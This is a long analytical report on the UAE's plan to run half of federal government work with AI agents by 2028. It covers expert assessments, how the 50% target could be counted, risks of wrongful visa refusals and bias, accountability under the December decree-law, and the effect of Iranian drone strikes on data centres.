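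Daley and D'Souza could both be right, because Daley was talking about what agents will be able to do and D'Souza about what employers will choose to do. How many staff an office keeps depends largely on how many people it takes to check the agents' work. Retraining ten clerks as supervisors makes little sense if one official can supervise the agents that replace them, but an office may keep most of its staff if every visa refusal needs careful human review. D'Souza's company also advises employers on their staff, so D'Souza is unlikely to tell a newspaper that those jobs will disappear.

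The job losses in the article were all in the private sector. Amazon was cutting 14,000 corporate roles and Standard Chartered 7,000 jobs, and both had cited AI as a reason. Companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so these figures are weak evidence of what agents can replace. They are an even weaker guide to the UAE's ministries, because government jobs have long been one of the main ways citizens of the Gulf states share in their country's oil wealth. That gives even a powerful ruler a reason to keep people employed.

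### Can an elected government learn from a ruler's plan?

ZeroHedge went from discussing the UAE to discussing Washington without mentioning that the two have different systems of government. The UAE has no elected parliament that could have blocked the plan. The Decoder treated this lack of democratic checks as a danger. The lack of checks also means that if agents run half of the UAE's federal government by 2028, this will not show that such a plan can overcome political resistance, because it will have met very little.

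The UAE could still teach elected governments a good deal about the technology by publishing how often agents make mistakes with visas, what each renewal costs and how many officials it takes to check the results. Other governments could use these figures whatever they thought of the way the UAE had introduced the system. Without the figures, visitors could not tell whether the plan was worth copying.

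DOGE may be the better guide to what would happen in the United States because, like the UAE plan, it was ordered from the top and had a deadline. Trump's order got it started at once, but it ran into trouble later, when courts reviewed what it had done and auditors asked for evidence. An American agency that let AI agents refuse benefits or permits would face the same courts. Court review would slow the agency down, but it might help people who lost a permit through a software error.

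### Quieter interest from economists and the crypto press

Other commentators took the plan seriously without treating it as a cure for anything. Marginal Revolution, the blog the economist Tyler Cowen runs with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, reprinted the English post with a single sentence of comment, which acknowledged that such announcements usually contain some public relations but continued, "I do not think this one is only PR."

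The blog did not give a reason. One possible reason is that the text it reproduced sets a deadline and names the people in charge. A government that only wanted publicity could have left both out and avoided the risk of failing publicly in 2028.

The cryptocurrency press was also interested in the plan. BeInCrypto looked for rivals to the UAE, which was more checking than most general newspapers did. Dubai has spent years attracting cryptocurrency companies, so many of the site's readers probably do business there and would notice a change in how it handles visas and licences.

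Marginal Revolution's judgement is easier to defend than ZeroHedge's because the blog claims much less. The UAE could carry out its plan in full and renew every visa in minutes, yet still employ as many officials as before.

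## Could it be done, and what could go wrong?

Unlike most general reports, the trade press and a few specialists discussed whether ministries could hand half their work to agents by 2028, and what would happen to people whose cases the agents got wrong. Those who discussed feasibility mostly work in or with the Gulf and thought the target hard but possible. The harshest criticism of the plan came from two former officials who had worked on digital policy elsewhere.

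### Is two years enough?

Computer Weekly, a British magazine for people who buy and run information technology, quotes two experts at length in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*.

Manish Ranjan follows the software and cloud markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for the research company IDC. He said the UAE already had most of the computing capacity it would need to run agents on a large scale, which few governments can claim. He expected the hard part to be redesigning workflows, policies and processes.

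In the visa example, the immigration office asks the resident to upload a passport copy. An agent could collect and check that copy faster than a clerk. Redesigning the procedure would mean asking whether anyone needs the copy when another office already holds the passport record. The two offices would then have to agree on whose record counts, who may see it and who corrects it. Ranjan called such work a "multi-year" exercise for a federal government. The UAE has allowed two years, and in the article Ranjan does not say whether that is enough.

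Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the Abu Dhabi finance company Reem Finance, thought the target ambitious but credible. He said the UAE was "not starting from scratch" and cited UAE Pass and TAMM, the Abu Dhabi emirate's app for government services. UAE Pass is a good example because federal government services use it, but TAMM is a weaker one because an emirate's app shows little about the state of the federal ministries' records.

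The two men partly disagreed about computing. Roushdy thought a shortage of "sovereign" computing, meaning machines the UAE controls, could slow the most sensitive work. Both could be right if the country has plenty of capacity overall but too little that it would trust with security files.

Roushdy's main reservation was about how the target is defined. He called 50% "achievable if defined as AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", especially for simple services that many people use. He did not expect agents to decide complex cases on their own soon, because of problems with trust, governance and accountability.

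Neither man is disinterested. IDC sells research to technology companies and their customers, and both groups would want more of it if every ministry bought agents. Roushdy buys technology for a company that the UAE's central bank regulates, so he had little to gain from calling the prime minister's target unrealistic. But Ranjan's warning that the work takes years does little to promote sales, and Roushdy's reservation about the definition was the most useful remark in the article.

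MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI Within* made a similar diagnosis without quoting any outside expert. It named institutional capacity as the usual bottleneck when governments adopt AI, and presented retraining the federal workforce as the UAE's solution. Training would help with only part of the problem, because a clerk who has learned to supervise an agent would still lack the authority to drop a requirement that another ministry imposed.

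ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, held a closed-door discussion on agents in government. Participants said that many public services in the UAE still work in isolation from one another, and that several sets of rules can apply even within one emirate. They recommended starting with licence renewals, parking and permits, where there are many cases and mistakes do little damage. ORF did not name the participants, so readers cannot tell which of them had something to sell. (Elizabeth Heyes, who wrote the summary, acknowledges that she used ChatGPT to draft an outline.)

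### What counts towards 50%?

The Cabinet did not define the 50%, so officials have a lot of freedom in how they count it. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, and ten of them are simple renewals that make up 80% of its transactions. If agents take over those ten completely, the ministry has automated 10% of its services but 80% of its transactions. It would therefore meet the 50% target only if the target is measured in transactions.

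The ministry could instead automate 50 of the rarely used services. It would then have automated 50% of its services but only about 11% of its transactions, and most residents would notice no difference.

Counting assisted cases changes the figures again. Suppose the agents finish 600,000 of the 800,000 renewals alone and pass the rest to officials, perhaps because a document is missing. In 45 of the other services, an agent summarises each file, but an official still decides every case. The ministry now has at least five figures to choose from:

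| What the ministry counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Services in which agents finish cases alone | 10% |
| Services in which agents finish cases or assist | 55% |
| Transactions that agents finish alone | 60% |
| Transactions in the ten renewal services | 80% |
| Transactions that agents finish or assist with | 90% |

Four of the five are above 50%, and an honest official could defend any of them. Roushdy's definition would give 55% or 90%. Under a loose enough definition, a clerk who asks a chatbot to translate a letter also provides an AI-assisted service, so some ministries may have been close to the target before the Cabinet set it.

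None of these figures measures how much of the ministry's work the agents do. If 80% of its transactions were renewals that took an official five minutes each, and the rest took an hour each, automating every renewal would save only a quarter of the officials' time.

Officials have since added tasks to the target. In August, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* gave it as half of "operations, services, and tasks". One visa renewal involves many tasks, such as checking a date or sending a reminder, so a ministry that counted tasks could report progress in every service without handing any of them over completely to AI agents.

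Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reported that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each aim to convert 75% of their operations and services within two years, which is more than the national target. Both will also give awards to staff who build effective agents. The two bodies are headed by Al Gergawi and Sheikh Mansour, who are also in charge of the national project. Their enthusiasm may help the project, but the people responsible for the national target will also be reporting their own bodies' success against a higher one.

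The number of cases agents finish, published with the share that officials later had to correct, would be harder to inflate than any of these percentages.

### What the OECD's label means

The OECD's incident monitor lists the UAE plan as an "AI hazard", a label that language models produced from news reports. According to a disclaimer in the entry, its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

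The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor identifies and classifies events. A news service gathers about 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the summary. The OECD does not independently verify the information in the articles.

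The label is still somewhat selective. The OECD says it classifies roughly ten of the thousand or so AI events it analyses each day as incidents or hazards, though elsewhere on the same page it gives an average of thirty. The harms it counts include human rights violations, and letting software handle half of a government's work could plausibly lead to some.

The evidence behind this entry is thin, however. The OECD lists five articles, all dated 23 April, from the Indian channel News18, Marginal Revolution, BeInCrypto, the Dubai magazine Arabian Business and "The Guardian". "The Guardian" is almost certainly the Nigerian newspaper rather than the British one, because the headline in the OECD's list exactly matches The Guardian Nigeria's *UAE to power 50% of government with Agentic AI in two years*.

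The Nigerian article retells Sheikh Mohammed's post, including the line that people come first. It quotes nobody outside the government and doesn't warn of any risk. The OECD's model described the article as positive about the plan but inferred a "credible risk" from the plan's scale and the kind of work involved. It also classified the Marginal Revolution post as describing a hazard, although the blog had added only a sentence of mild approval.

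The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so the entry was complete before the plan's most prominent critics had published anything, and long before the UAE passed a law on the subject.

### Wrong refusals

In a column that the Taipei Times (2026) printed on 7 May, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the UAE's plan "reckless". Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as a senior official there. Stojmenova Duh is a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation and teaches electrical engineering at the University of Ljubljana.

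They argued that an agent's mistakes spread further than a clerk's. A clerk who misreads a rule may turn down a few families before a colleague notices, while an agent that misreads it can turn down everyone in the same position. Agents also work in steps, each building on the one before, so by the time someone discovers the harm, it may be impossible to find the step that caused it. The person affected has to prove that the system is wrong, which is hardest for people who have little time or money or don't speak the language well.

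However, an AI agent's mistakes can be easier to correct than those of human clerks. If an agent makes the same mistake in a thousand cases, an office that keeps good records can find them all with one search and correct them together. Clerks make many different mistakes, and many of those are never found. The size of the risk therefore depends largely on whether anyone is looking for errors and has a reason to admit them.

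Ramos and Stojmenova Duh cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as one of several failures. Between 2015 and 2019 the government pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in debts. The system often averaged a person's income over the whole year, so someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits while unemployed seemed to have been earning all along. Recipients had to prove otherwise. A Royal Commission later found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI agents, which suggests that issuing unchecked decisions is a greater danger than using sophisticated software.

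Most of the column's other examples also concern welfare, so they are an imperfect guide to the UAE, where most residents are foreigners and rely on the state more for permission to stay than for benefits. The closest parallel is the column's imagined migrant worker. An agent cannot interpret his employer's filings and refuses to renew his residency, leaving him in effect undocumented. Someone wrongly refused in this way could lose their job and home within weeks.

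Ramos and Stojmenova Duh were less careful with the UAE's words. They joined a phrase from the English post to one from the Cabinet statement when they wrote that AI would analyse, decide and execute "without human intervention". They also criticised the government for judging ministries on speed and mastery of AI, but did not mention that Sheikh Mohammed's post also listed quality of implementation. Still, official language gave them plenty to object to. Five days after their column appeared, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* again described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

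The UAE gave its most substantial reply on 8 December, in a federal decree-law on government bodies' use of AI. Al Amir (2026) reported in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that the law prohibits AI systems from exercising discretionary powers. Officials use these powers when the rules leave them a choice, such as whether to excuse a late application. An agent may analyse such a case and recommend a decision, but a person has to make it.

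The April statement left open whether an agent could refuse a visa. The law largely settles this. It also lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions without changing the separate law that governs each of them. If a rule bars anyone from renewing a visa without a valid medical test, refusing an applicant who lacks one may involve no discretion, so an agent might be allowed to do it. The Cabinet still has to issue the detailed regulations.

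Reports of the law also differ on how much checking it requires. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) says in its summary that AI-generated decisions "need human review". Al Amir reported that oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. An official would have to look at every refusal under the first account, but an office might check only a sample of the routine ones under the second.

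Human review can also become a formality. Presight says it processes two million decisions a day for the UAE government. Spending one minute on each would take more than 4,000 officials working eight hours a day. Most of those decisions are probably trivial, but the volume shows why "human oversight" can mean anything from reading a file to pressing a button. Two weeks before the law, Al Hassan (2026) argued in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, a comment piece for The National, that institutions must maintain human judgment and accountability if they want to preserve trust.

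ORF's participants wanted people to keep the central role in decisions on immigration, health care, welfare, security and the courts. They also named licence renewals and permits as good places for agents to start. A visa renewal belongs in both groups because it is usually routine but becomes an immigration decision when something goes wrong. An office could let an agent approve the straightforward renewals and send every possible refusal to an official. This would save most of the time that renewals take, and the worst the agent could do alone would be to wrongly approve someone.

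Some foreign outlets took the UAE's safeguards on trust well before the law existed. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026), published in India in August, reported that the UAE's model kept officials in charge of consequential decisions, but quoted no official or document to support this. Its warning that an agent could wrongly cancel a benefit or deny a pension was about India.

### Bias in a country of many languages

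Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population, and their documents come from all over the world. Ranjan told Computer Weekly that bias was a particular concern in such a multilingual and multicultural population. He wanted governments to keep auditing their models once they were in use, because testing before launch was not enough.

In the visa example, an agent can be biased without anyone intending it. A resident's name may be "Mohammed" in the passport and "Muhammad" on the lease, and some passports from southern India give only one name. An agent trained on few such cases may treat them as mismatches and delay the application. People from some countries would then wait longer or receive more refusals, even though no rule mentions nationality.

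An average error rate can hide this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent handles 900 applications from people whose names it reads well and gets 1% wrong, and another 100 from people whose names it reads badly and gets 10% wrong. That makes 19 mistakes in 1,000 applications, or 1.9%, which would look good in an annual report even though one in ten people in the smaller group got the wrong answer.

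The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, another case in the Taipei Times column, involved more direct discrimination, because the system treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of possible fraud. Discrimination would be harder to identify in immigration, because visa rules in most countries treat nationalities differently. An auditor would have to separate the differences the law requires from those the agent introduced.

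The December law partly meets Ranjan's request because it requires federal bodies to assess a system's risks before and during its use. Al Amir's account mentions no duty to compare error rates between groups or to publish them. Without that comparison, a ministry could assess its agent carefully and still miss that the agent makes more errors for some groups than for others.

Agents could also make public services fairer. ORF expected them to improve access through multilingual and personalised services. A resident who reads Malayalam but little Arabic or English might do better with an agent that explains a form in Malayalam than with a clerk who doesn't speak it.

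### Who answers for an agent's decision?

Gulf News and Fox News had raised the question of responsibility in the spring. ORF's participants thought it could fall on the software's developer, the company that installs it, the government agency or the individual official. They wanted governments to settle who is responsible before deployment and to put a named official in charge of each highly autonomous system. They also asked for complete logs, independent certification and a "kill switch" to stop an agent that misbehaves.

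Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* includes similar advice from Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo. Pagar said every AI system should have a designated owner, and people should be able to get an explanation of a decision AI had influenced and challenge it where necessary. Pagar also thought Gulf governments had often written good AI policies but had not yet built them into daily work. The article's other expert, Nasser Ali Khasawneh of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, expected the government to keep matching its controls to the level of risk.

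Konexo is part of Eversheds Sutherland, so both experts work for the same group, which sells advice on these matters. That business interest probably made them more tactful, and they praised the region's governments warmly, but their practical suggestions are specific enough to judge on their merits.

The UAE's own press raised the question too. In October, the Al Bayan columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji asked readers to imagine an algorithm making a decision about their future, then asked who would review it and who would be responsible if it was wrong. Local newspapers could evidently raise the problem in general terms, even if they rarely criticised the government's plan itself.

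The December law is fairly clear about who is responsible. According to Al Amir, responsibility stays with the competent authority, and using an AI system does not transfer any of the authority's powers to it. A ministry therefore cannot tell the family in the visa example that the software made the decision and nobody is to blame. It must also tell them if AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences, and they keep their existing rights to object and ask for a review.

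These protections answer much of Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's charge that governments give up their accountability when they automate decisions. But the law preserves the existing ways to appeal and, on Al Amir's account, adds no new ones. The family would still have to show that the refusal was wrong, which was the critics' point about the burden of proof. Al Amir also does not say whether each system must have a named owner, as Pagar and ORF's participants had wanted, or whether a ministry must compensate people for an agent's mistakes.

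ORF's participants wanted legislation before large-scale deployment, and they listed taxation among the areas that need strong human oversight. The National (2026) had reported in May that UAE officials were already using agents to manage tax audits, more than six months before the law. If those early projects were small, the UAE may still have legislated before large-scale deployment.

### Oversight without elections

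Robodebt ended in a country where people could sue the government, journalists could investigate it and voters could replace it. The Decoder had briefly objected in April that the UAE lacks such checks.

Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes a "zero-tolerance policy" towards critics, which the authorities enforce through surveillance at home and abroad. According to the organisation, the policy has dismantled independent civil society and made many people censor themselves, and many critics are serving long prison terms after unfair trials. The report came out before the April announcement, so it does not assess the plan, but it describes the conditions in which people would have to find and publicise an agent's mistakes.

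The most developed argument about AI and political power in the UAE concerns Sheikh Mohammed's earlier plan, announced in April 2025, to have AI help write the country's laws. The main concern in *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on the website of the American security expert Bruce Schneier, was that the country's hereditary rulers would use AI to write and enforce whatever policies they liked while making those policies look objective. The article did not share the general alarm about invented facts and inhuman judgments, pointing out that people make mistakes in laws too and that residents of undemocratic states already live under arbitrary rules.

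Agents would be particularly useful for enforcement. A clerk who thinks a rule is cruel can lose the file or find an exception, and a ruler who wants the rule applied needs thousands of clerks to go along with it. An agent applies the rule as its managers wrote it, so it also would not turn down an applicant out of personal dislike. Whether residents gain or lose depends on the rules, which most residents have no say in.

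The essay also suggested that AI could be put to better use helping a government listen to more people. The lawmaking plan included interactive platforms where the public could comment on legislation. The essay called on Emirati residents to hold their government to that promise, although Human Rights Watch's account suggests that doing so could be dangerous.

The government has replied to concerns about the lawmaking project. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* reports an official's assurance that the system will operate within the rule of law, support due process and remain under "full human oversight and accountability". The December law takes an important step by turning similar promises about AI in federal offices into legal duties. But the government that wrote the law also chooses the agents, employs the officials who supervise them and decides how much to publish about their mistakes.

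A foreign resident who receives a wrong refusal can file a grievance with the authority that issued it. If hundreds of others were refused for the same reason, the resident may have no safe way to find them.

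## What did the war with Iran have to do with it?

In the eight weeks before the announcement, Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE. Some of the drones hit data centres, which AI agents cannot run without. Foreign reports on the plan barely mentioned the attacks, and searches found nothing to show whether the war influenced the Cabinet's decision.

### From the first strikes to the truce

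The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran. Iran attacked the UAE the same day. By 3 March it had attacked the UAE more than any other country, including Israel, according to Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads* (2026).

The UAE's defence ministry published running totals of what Iran had fired. The figures below come from WAM's *UAE Thwarts Most Iranian Missiles and Drones, Casualties Include Foreign Nationals* (2026) and two reports in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, *UAE air defences engage 23 ballistic missiles, 56 UAVs* (2026) and *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026).

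| Total up to | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 238 | 8 | 1,422 |
| 4 April | 498 | 23 | 2,141 |
| 8 April | 537 | 26 | 2,256 |

Almost two-thirds of the drones came in the first nine days. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the March figures count what the UAE detected and the April ones count what its air defences "engaged", which could include misses. The ministry was more precise in March, when it reported that 80 drones had come down inside the country. Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) reported that officials began to share less about interceptions after the first ten days, and quoted an expert who suggested "operational security" might be the reason. The totals are therefore a better guide to the size of the attack than to the damage.

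By 4 April the attacks had killed 13 people: two soldiers, a Moroccan civilian working for the armed forces, and ten people from Pakistan, Nepal, Bangladesh, India, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. By 8 April they had injured 224, including some Iranians.

President Trump announced a truce on 7 April. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, a Tel Aviv University study by Fainberg and Fadlon, dates the ceasefire to 8 April, when the UAE still engaged 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones. On 21 April, hours before the truce was due to end, Trump extended it but kept up the American blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Semafor's *Trump extends ceasefire with Iran*. The extension had no end date, and Bloomberg Government's *US and Iran Deadlocked Over Hormuz After Trump Extends Truce* (2026) described the peace talks as stuck. NPR's *Iran attacks ships in Hormuz Strait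 as the U.S. continues its blockade* (2026) reported that three ships came under fire in the strait on 22 April.

Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan the next day, during a shaky truce. The truce held over the UAE for less than two more weeks. On 4 May the country intercepted 15 Iranian missiles and four drones, but others apparently got through, since an oil facility in Fujairah was damaged. The Washington Examiner's *UAE says it intercepted 15 Iranian missiles in first major ceasefire violation* (2026) reported that the attack wounded three Indians. Another attack that month brought the number of injured to 230, according to Nukta's *Iran attack on UAE leaves three injured, defense ministry says*.

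### Drones against the cloud

On 1 March, drones damaged three data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. They belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

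404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that Amazon's first notices about the strikes mentioned only "objects" that had struck a data centre and caused "sparks and fire". About 60 AWS services went down. The failures disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. It is unclear whether any federal ministry lost a service.

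Iran said it attacked data centres because the United States supported the Gulf's AI industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry*. The American military also runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though it did not disclose whether the strikes had affected that system. A bank or ministry that rents space from AWS can therefore be harmed by a conflict in which it has no part. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) noted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the cloud consists of buildings that drones can reach.

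### Who connected the plan with the war?

Drones had hit the UAE's data centres less than eight weeks before the AI plan was reported, which might have been relevant to a country that would soon depend on AI agents. None of the seven reports compared earlier mentions the attacks. Neither does a longer article in The Deep Dive, a Canadian site, which compares the plan with policies in the United States, the European Union and China. The Deep Dive had reported on 20 April that the war was draining the UAE's reserves, so its editors knew about the war but still treated the AI plan as a separate story.

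The OECD's monitor also omitted the attacks. It lists the risk of "operational disruptions" if the agents fail or someone misuses them, but not the risk of an enemy cutting off their power. Its models drew on the first day's articles, which contained little to suggest that risk.

Most of these reporters probably left out the war because their source texts did. Many were also writing short technology items, and colleagues would have been covering Iran.

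Searches in Hebrew, Romanian, French and Russian found no remark on the timing either. Israeli readers did hear about the attacks, because an Israeli news agency carried WAM's casualty reports. The one French item found, Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), is an August summary of an article from the English-language site AI News. It presents the plan as a new stage in a strategy that began in 2017.

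The outlets that did bring AI and the war together were mostly writing about the UAE's AI industry as a whole, and they did so later. They also disagreed about the effect:

- The American think tank Atlantic Council listed the war among the country's weaknesses. Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026), published in May, notes in one sentence that Iran had "threatened" the UAE's AI infrastructure, which is mild for two data centres that drones had already hit.
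- The German broadcaster DW was blunter in June. The headline of DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) treats the disruption as a fact, while the introduction says only that the country's ambitions "face pressure" and adds that it is known for its resilience in business.
- In July, business leaders gave the American news site Axios a much more cheerful account. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) reported their view that AI investment from around the world had kept the UAE powerful during the conflict.

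All three discussed the UAE as a place to build and sell AI. An investor can worry about a data centre in Abu Dhabi without caring how a ministry renews visas, so none of this is evidence about why the Cabinet acted.

The defence ministry's own AI programme got different treatment. AI for the armed forces was easy to link with the war, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Defense Capabilities Through AI Innovation* introduced the programme with a reference to "months of geopolitical tensions".

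### Why April?

No source found quotes an official or a document explaining why the Cabinet chose 23 April. Any explanation of the date is therefore a guess, though the evidence supports some guesses better than others.

The best-supported answer is that the plan was already on its way. Abu Dhabi had set out its own programme for 2025 to 2027 in the Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*. That programme covered only the emirate, but the federal government had been moving in the same direction. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* reported Sheikh Mohammed's promise that AI would make lawmaking "faster and more precise". In January 2026, a month before the war, the federal government took a white paper on AI-assisted lawmaking to the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores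 AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. On 23 April the Cabinet approved a code for government services and two data policies along with the AI plan. Officials are very unlikely to have drafted all of these in the two days after Trump extended the truce.

This explains the general direction but not the date or the 50% target. The public record doesn't show whether the Cabinet agreed on the target in January and waited for the missiles to stop before announcing it, or added it in April to make an existing plan sound bolder.

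A second guess is that the Cabinet wanted to show that government was carrying on as normal. Its statement on Dubai Media Office's website does not mention Iran or the attacks, although the ministers of defence and foreign affairs both attended the meeting. It covers a digital system for postal addresses, 16 international agreements and the UAE's plans to host events for World Mathematics Day. A government that wanted to look calm might publish a list like this, but so might one that was just getting through its agenda. Officials kept the war out of announcements about other things, but they were not hiding it, since the defence ministry had published daily counts for weeks.

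For comparison, Dubai announced its programme to move private companies to agentic AI on 4 May, the day Iran broke the truce. Dubai's officials cannot have timed the announcement to match an attack they did not know was coming, so a striking date is weak evidence of a deliberate message.

Perhaps the Cabinet hoped to reassure investors and foreign residents. Three weeks before the announcement, the local newspaper Aletihad was already presenting AI as a source of strength in a crisis. In *UAE strengthens resilience through rapid AI development*, Ibrahim (2026) wrote that AI could strengthen "national resilience in an evolving regional landscape". The next day, another 23 ballistic missiles and 56 drones were fired at the UAE. In May, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* that industry experts said agents could make government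 faster and more predictable, and that this might give the UAE an economic advantage.

But a company deciding whether to keep its staff in Dubai has to consider both how long their visas take and whether a missile might hit the office, and agents can help only with the visas. Nor can agents protect foreign residents, who made up at least 11 of the 13 dead and could leave if they felt unsafe. The plan may still have reassured some people by suggesting that the government expected to be working normally in 2028, but confirming this would require asking them. The business leaders in Axios' article credited investment in AI, not the reform of ministries.

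The last guess is that the war left the government short of money. The Cabinet did hope to cut operating costs, and The Deep Dive's headlines from that week show financial strain. On 20 April it reported that the UAE was asking Washington for a "dollar lifeline", and two days later that Trump was open to a currency swap, in which a central bank temporarily exchanges its own currency for dollars.

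Employing fewer clerks would do little to relieve a shortage of dollars in the short term, however, because the UAE pays them in dirhams. The plan would also cost money at first, so a Cabinet that needed cash by the summer would have had quicker options, such as a hiring freeze. The war may have made long-term savings more attractive, but the April statement does not present the plan as an emergency measure. Ministries may also have lost foreign staff who went home during the attacks, though searches found no report of this.

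### What if the data centre goes down?

Cloud companies plan for data centres to fail. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones", which have separate power supplies, so that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. The strikes on 1 March took two of the three zones in its UAE region offline.

Losing a second zone can do much more harm than losing the first. Suppose a visa service runs in all three zones and normally uses two-thirds of its capacity in each. If one zone fails, the other two can take over its work by running at full capacity. If two fail, the remaining zone can handle at most half the applications, and the ministry has to decide which ones to process.

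AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). That is sensible advice for a food-delivery company, but for a government it usually means sending passport records and security checks to computers in another country, under that country's laws. Keeping the data in the UAE protects it from foreign courts but leaves it within range of Iranian drones. One compromise is to store an encrypted copy abroad and keep the key in the UAE, though an agent could not work on the copy until someone decrypted it.

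The UAE has been building large shared systems. Abu Dhabi's government is developing a cloud with Microsoft and the local company Core42 to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to the UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP*. At that volume, an average hour offline would interrupt about 460,000 interactions. Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026) reported that the federal government chose a single platform for its agents in November so that ministries would not each have to build their own. Sharing a platform makes it cheaper to protect properly, but one failure could stop many ministries at once.

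The platform is to run inside secure government infrastructure. Its partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. Iran said it hit data centres because of American support for Gulf AI, so these companies' involvement could make the platform a more tempting target. However, the partnerships do not establish whose buildings the agents run in, and the government may have spread them over several sites.

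Searches found no public explanation of where the agents' backup would run or how ministries would operate without the agents, and the Cabinet statement doesn't cover either question. The government may have good backup and be keeping it secret because a published list of sites would help Iran. But it could say how quickly each service should recover without revealing where the backup sites are.

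A data centre outage would take down an ordinary visa website too, but an agent is more exposed because it needs several systems at once, including the AI model, the digital identity service, the passport records and the payment system. If one fails halfway through, the family may have paid the fee without submitting the application. A well-designed agent records each completed step, so when the power returns it can resume without charging the family again.

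Attackers can also get in through the network. A senior UAE official said the country faced more than 500,000 cyberattacks a day during the conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official*. Such counts often include automated probes that are unlikely to succeed, so the number is a poor measure of the danger. SC Media's *AI-exploiting cyberattacks thwarted by UAE* describes more serious attempts to infiltrate networks and deploy ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The country's Cyber Security Council said it had foiled them but gave few details.

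A hacker who takes over an agent could do more damage than one who makes a chatbot give residents wrong information. Depending on what the ministry lets the agent do, the hacker might be able to approve visas or delete applications. Requiring an official to approve unusual actions would limit the damage, as would giving each agent access only to the records it needs.

The oldest form of backup is a clerk who can do the job by hand. That works only if the ministry still employs enough clerks and they have handled ordinary renewals recently enough to remember how. They would also need records they could read during an outage, because the Cabinet has made digital records the official source of core data. A visa office could prepare by printing a few essential lists and practising for a day each year with the agents switched off. It could also declare in advance that any visa expiring during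 an outage stays valid until the system returns, which would protect families without relying on a computer.

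## Was the UAE the first, and how did other governments compare?

Sheikh Mohammed's claim to be first could mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

- The UAE may have been the first to set such a target. A dated official document can show this, as long as nobody finds an older one elsewhere.
- It may have been the first to use AI agents in government at all. For that it needs a working agent that went into service before anyone else's.
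- It may be the first to run a government on agents at this scale. This takes figures on how much of the work agents do, counted in the same way in several countries.

His English post made a claim about scale, which in April could only be a forecast because the project's first federal agents did not appear until May. The few reporters who checked the claim looked mainly for similar targets set by other governments.

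### The first to set such a target?

The Deep Dive made the widest comparison in the April coverage. It concluded that no other country had set "a binding national target at the UAE's scale". It wrote that the United States leaves AI largely to the market and that its federal agencies adopt agents separately. The European Union's AI Act puts safeguards ahead of speed, and China has no central timetable for using agents in civilian government.

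Much of this compares the UAE's target with other countries' regulations, but a government could regulate AI strictly and still automate half its own paperwork. The remarks about American agencies and China's lack of a timetable are more relevant.

"Binding" is also too strong, because the Cabinet that set the target can change it. The Deep Dive got the deadline wrong too. It cited an estimate by the research company Gartner that 40% of today's agents will not survive to 2027, and called this "the same deadline" as the UAE's, but the federal deadline is in 2028. Abu Dhabi's is 2027, so it may have mixed up the two plans.

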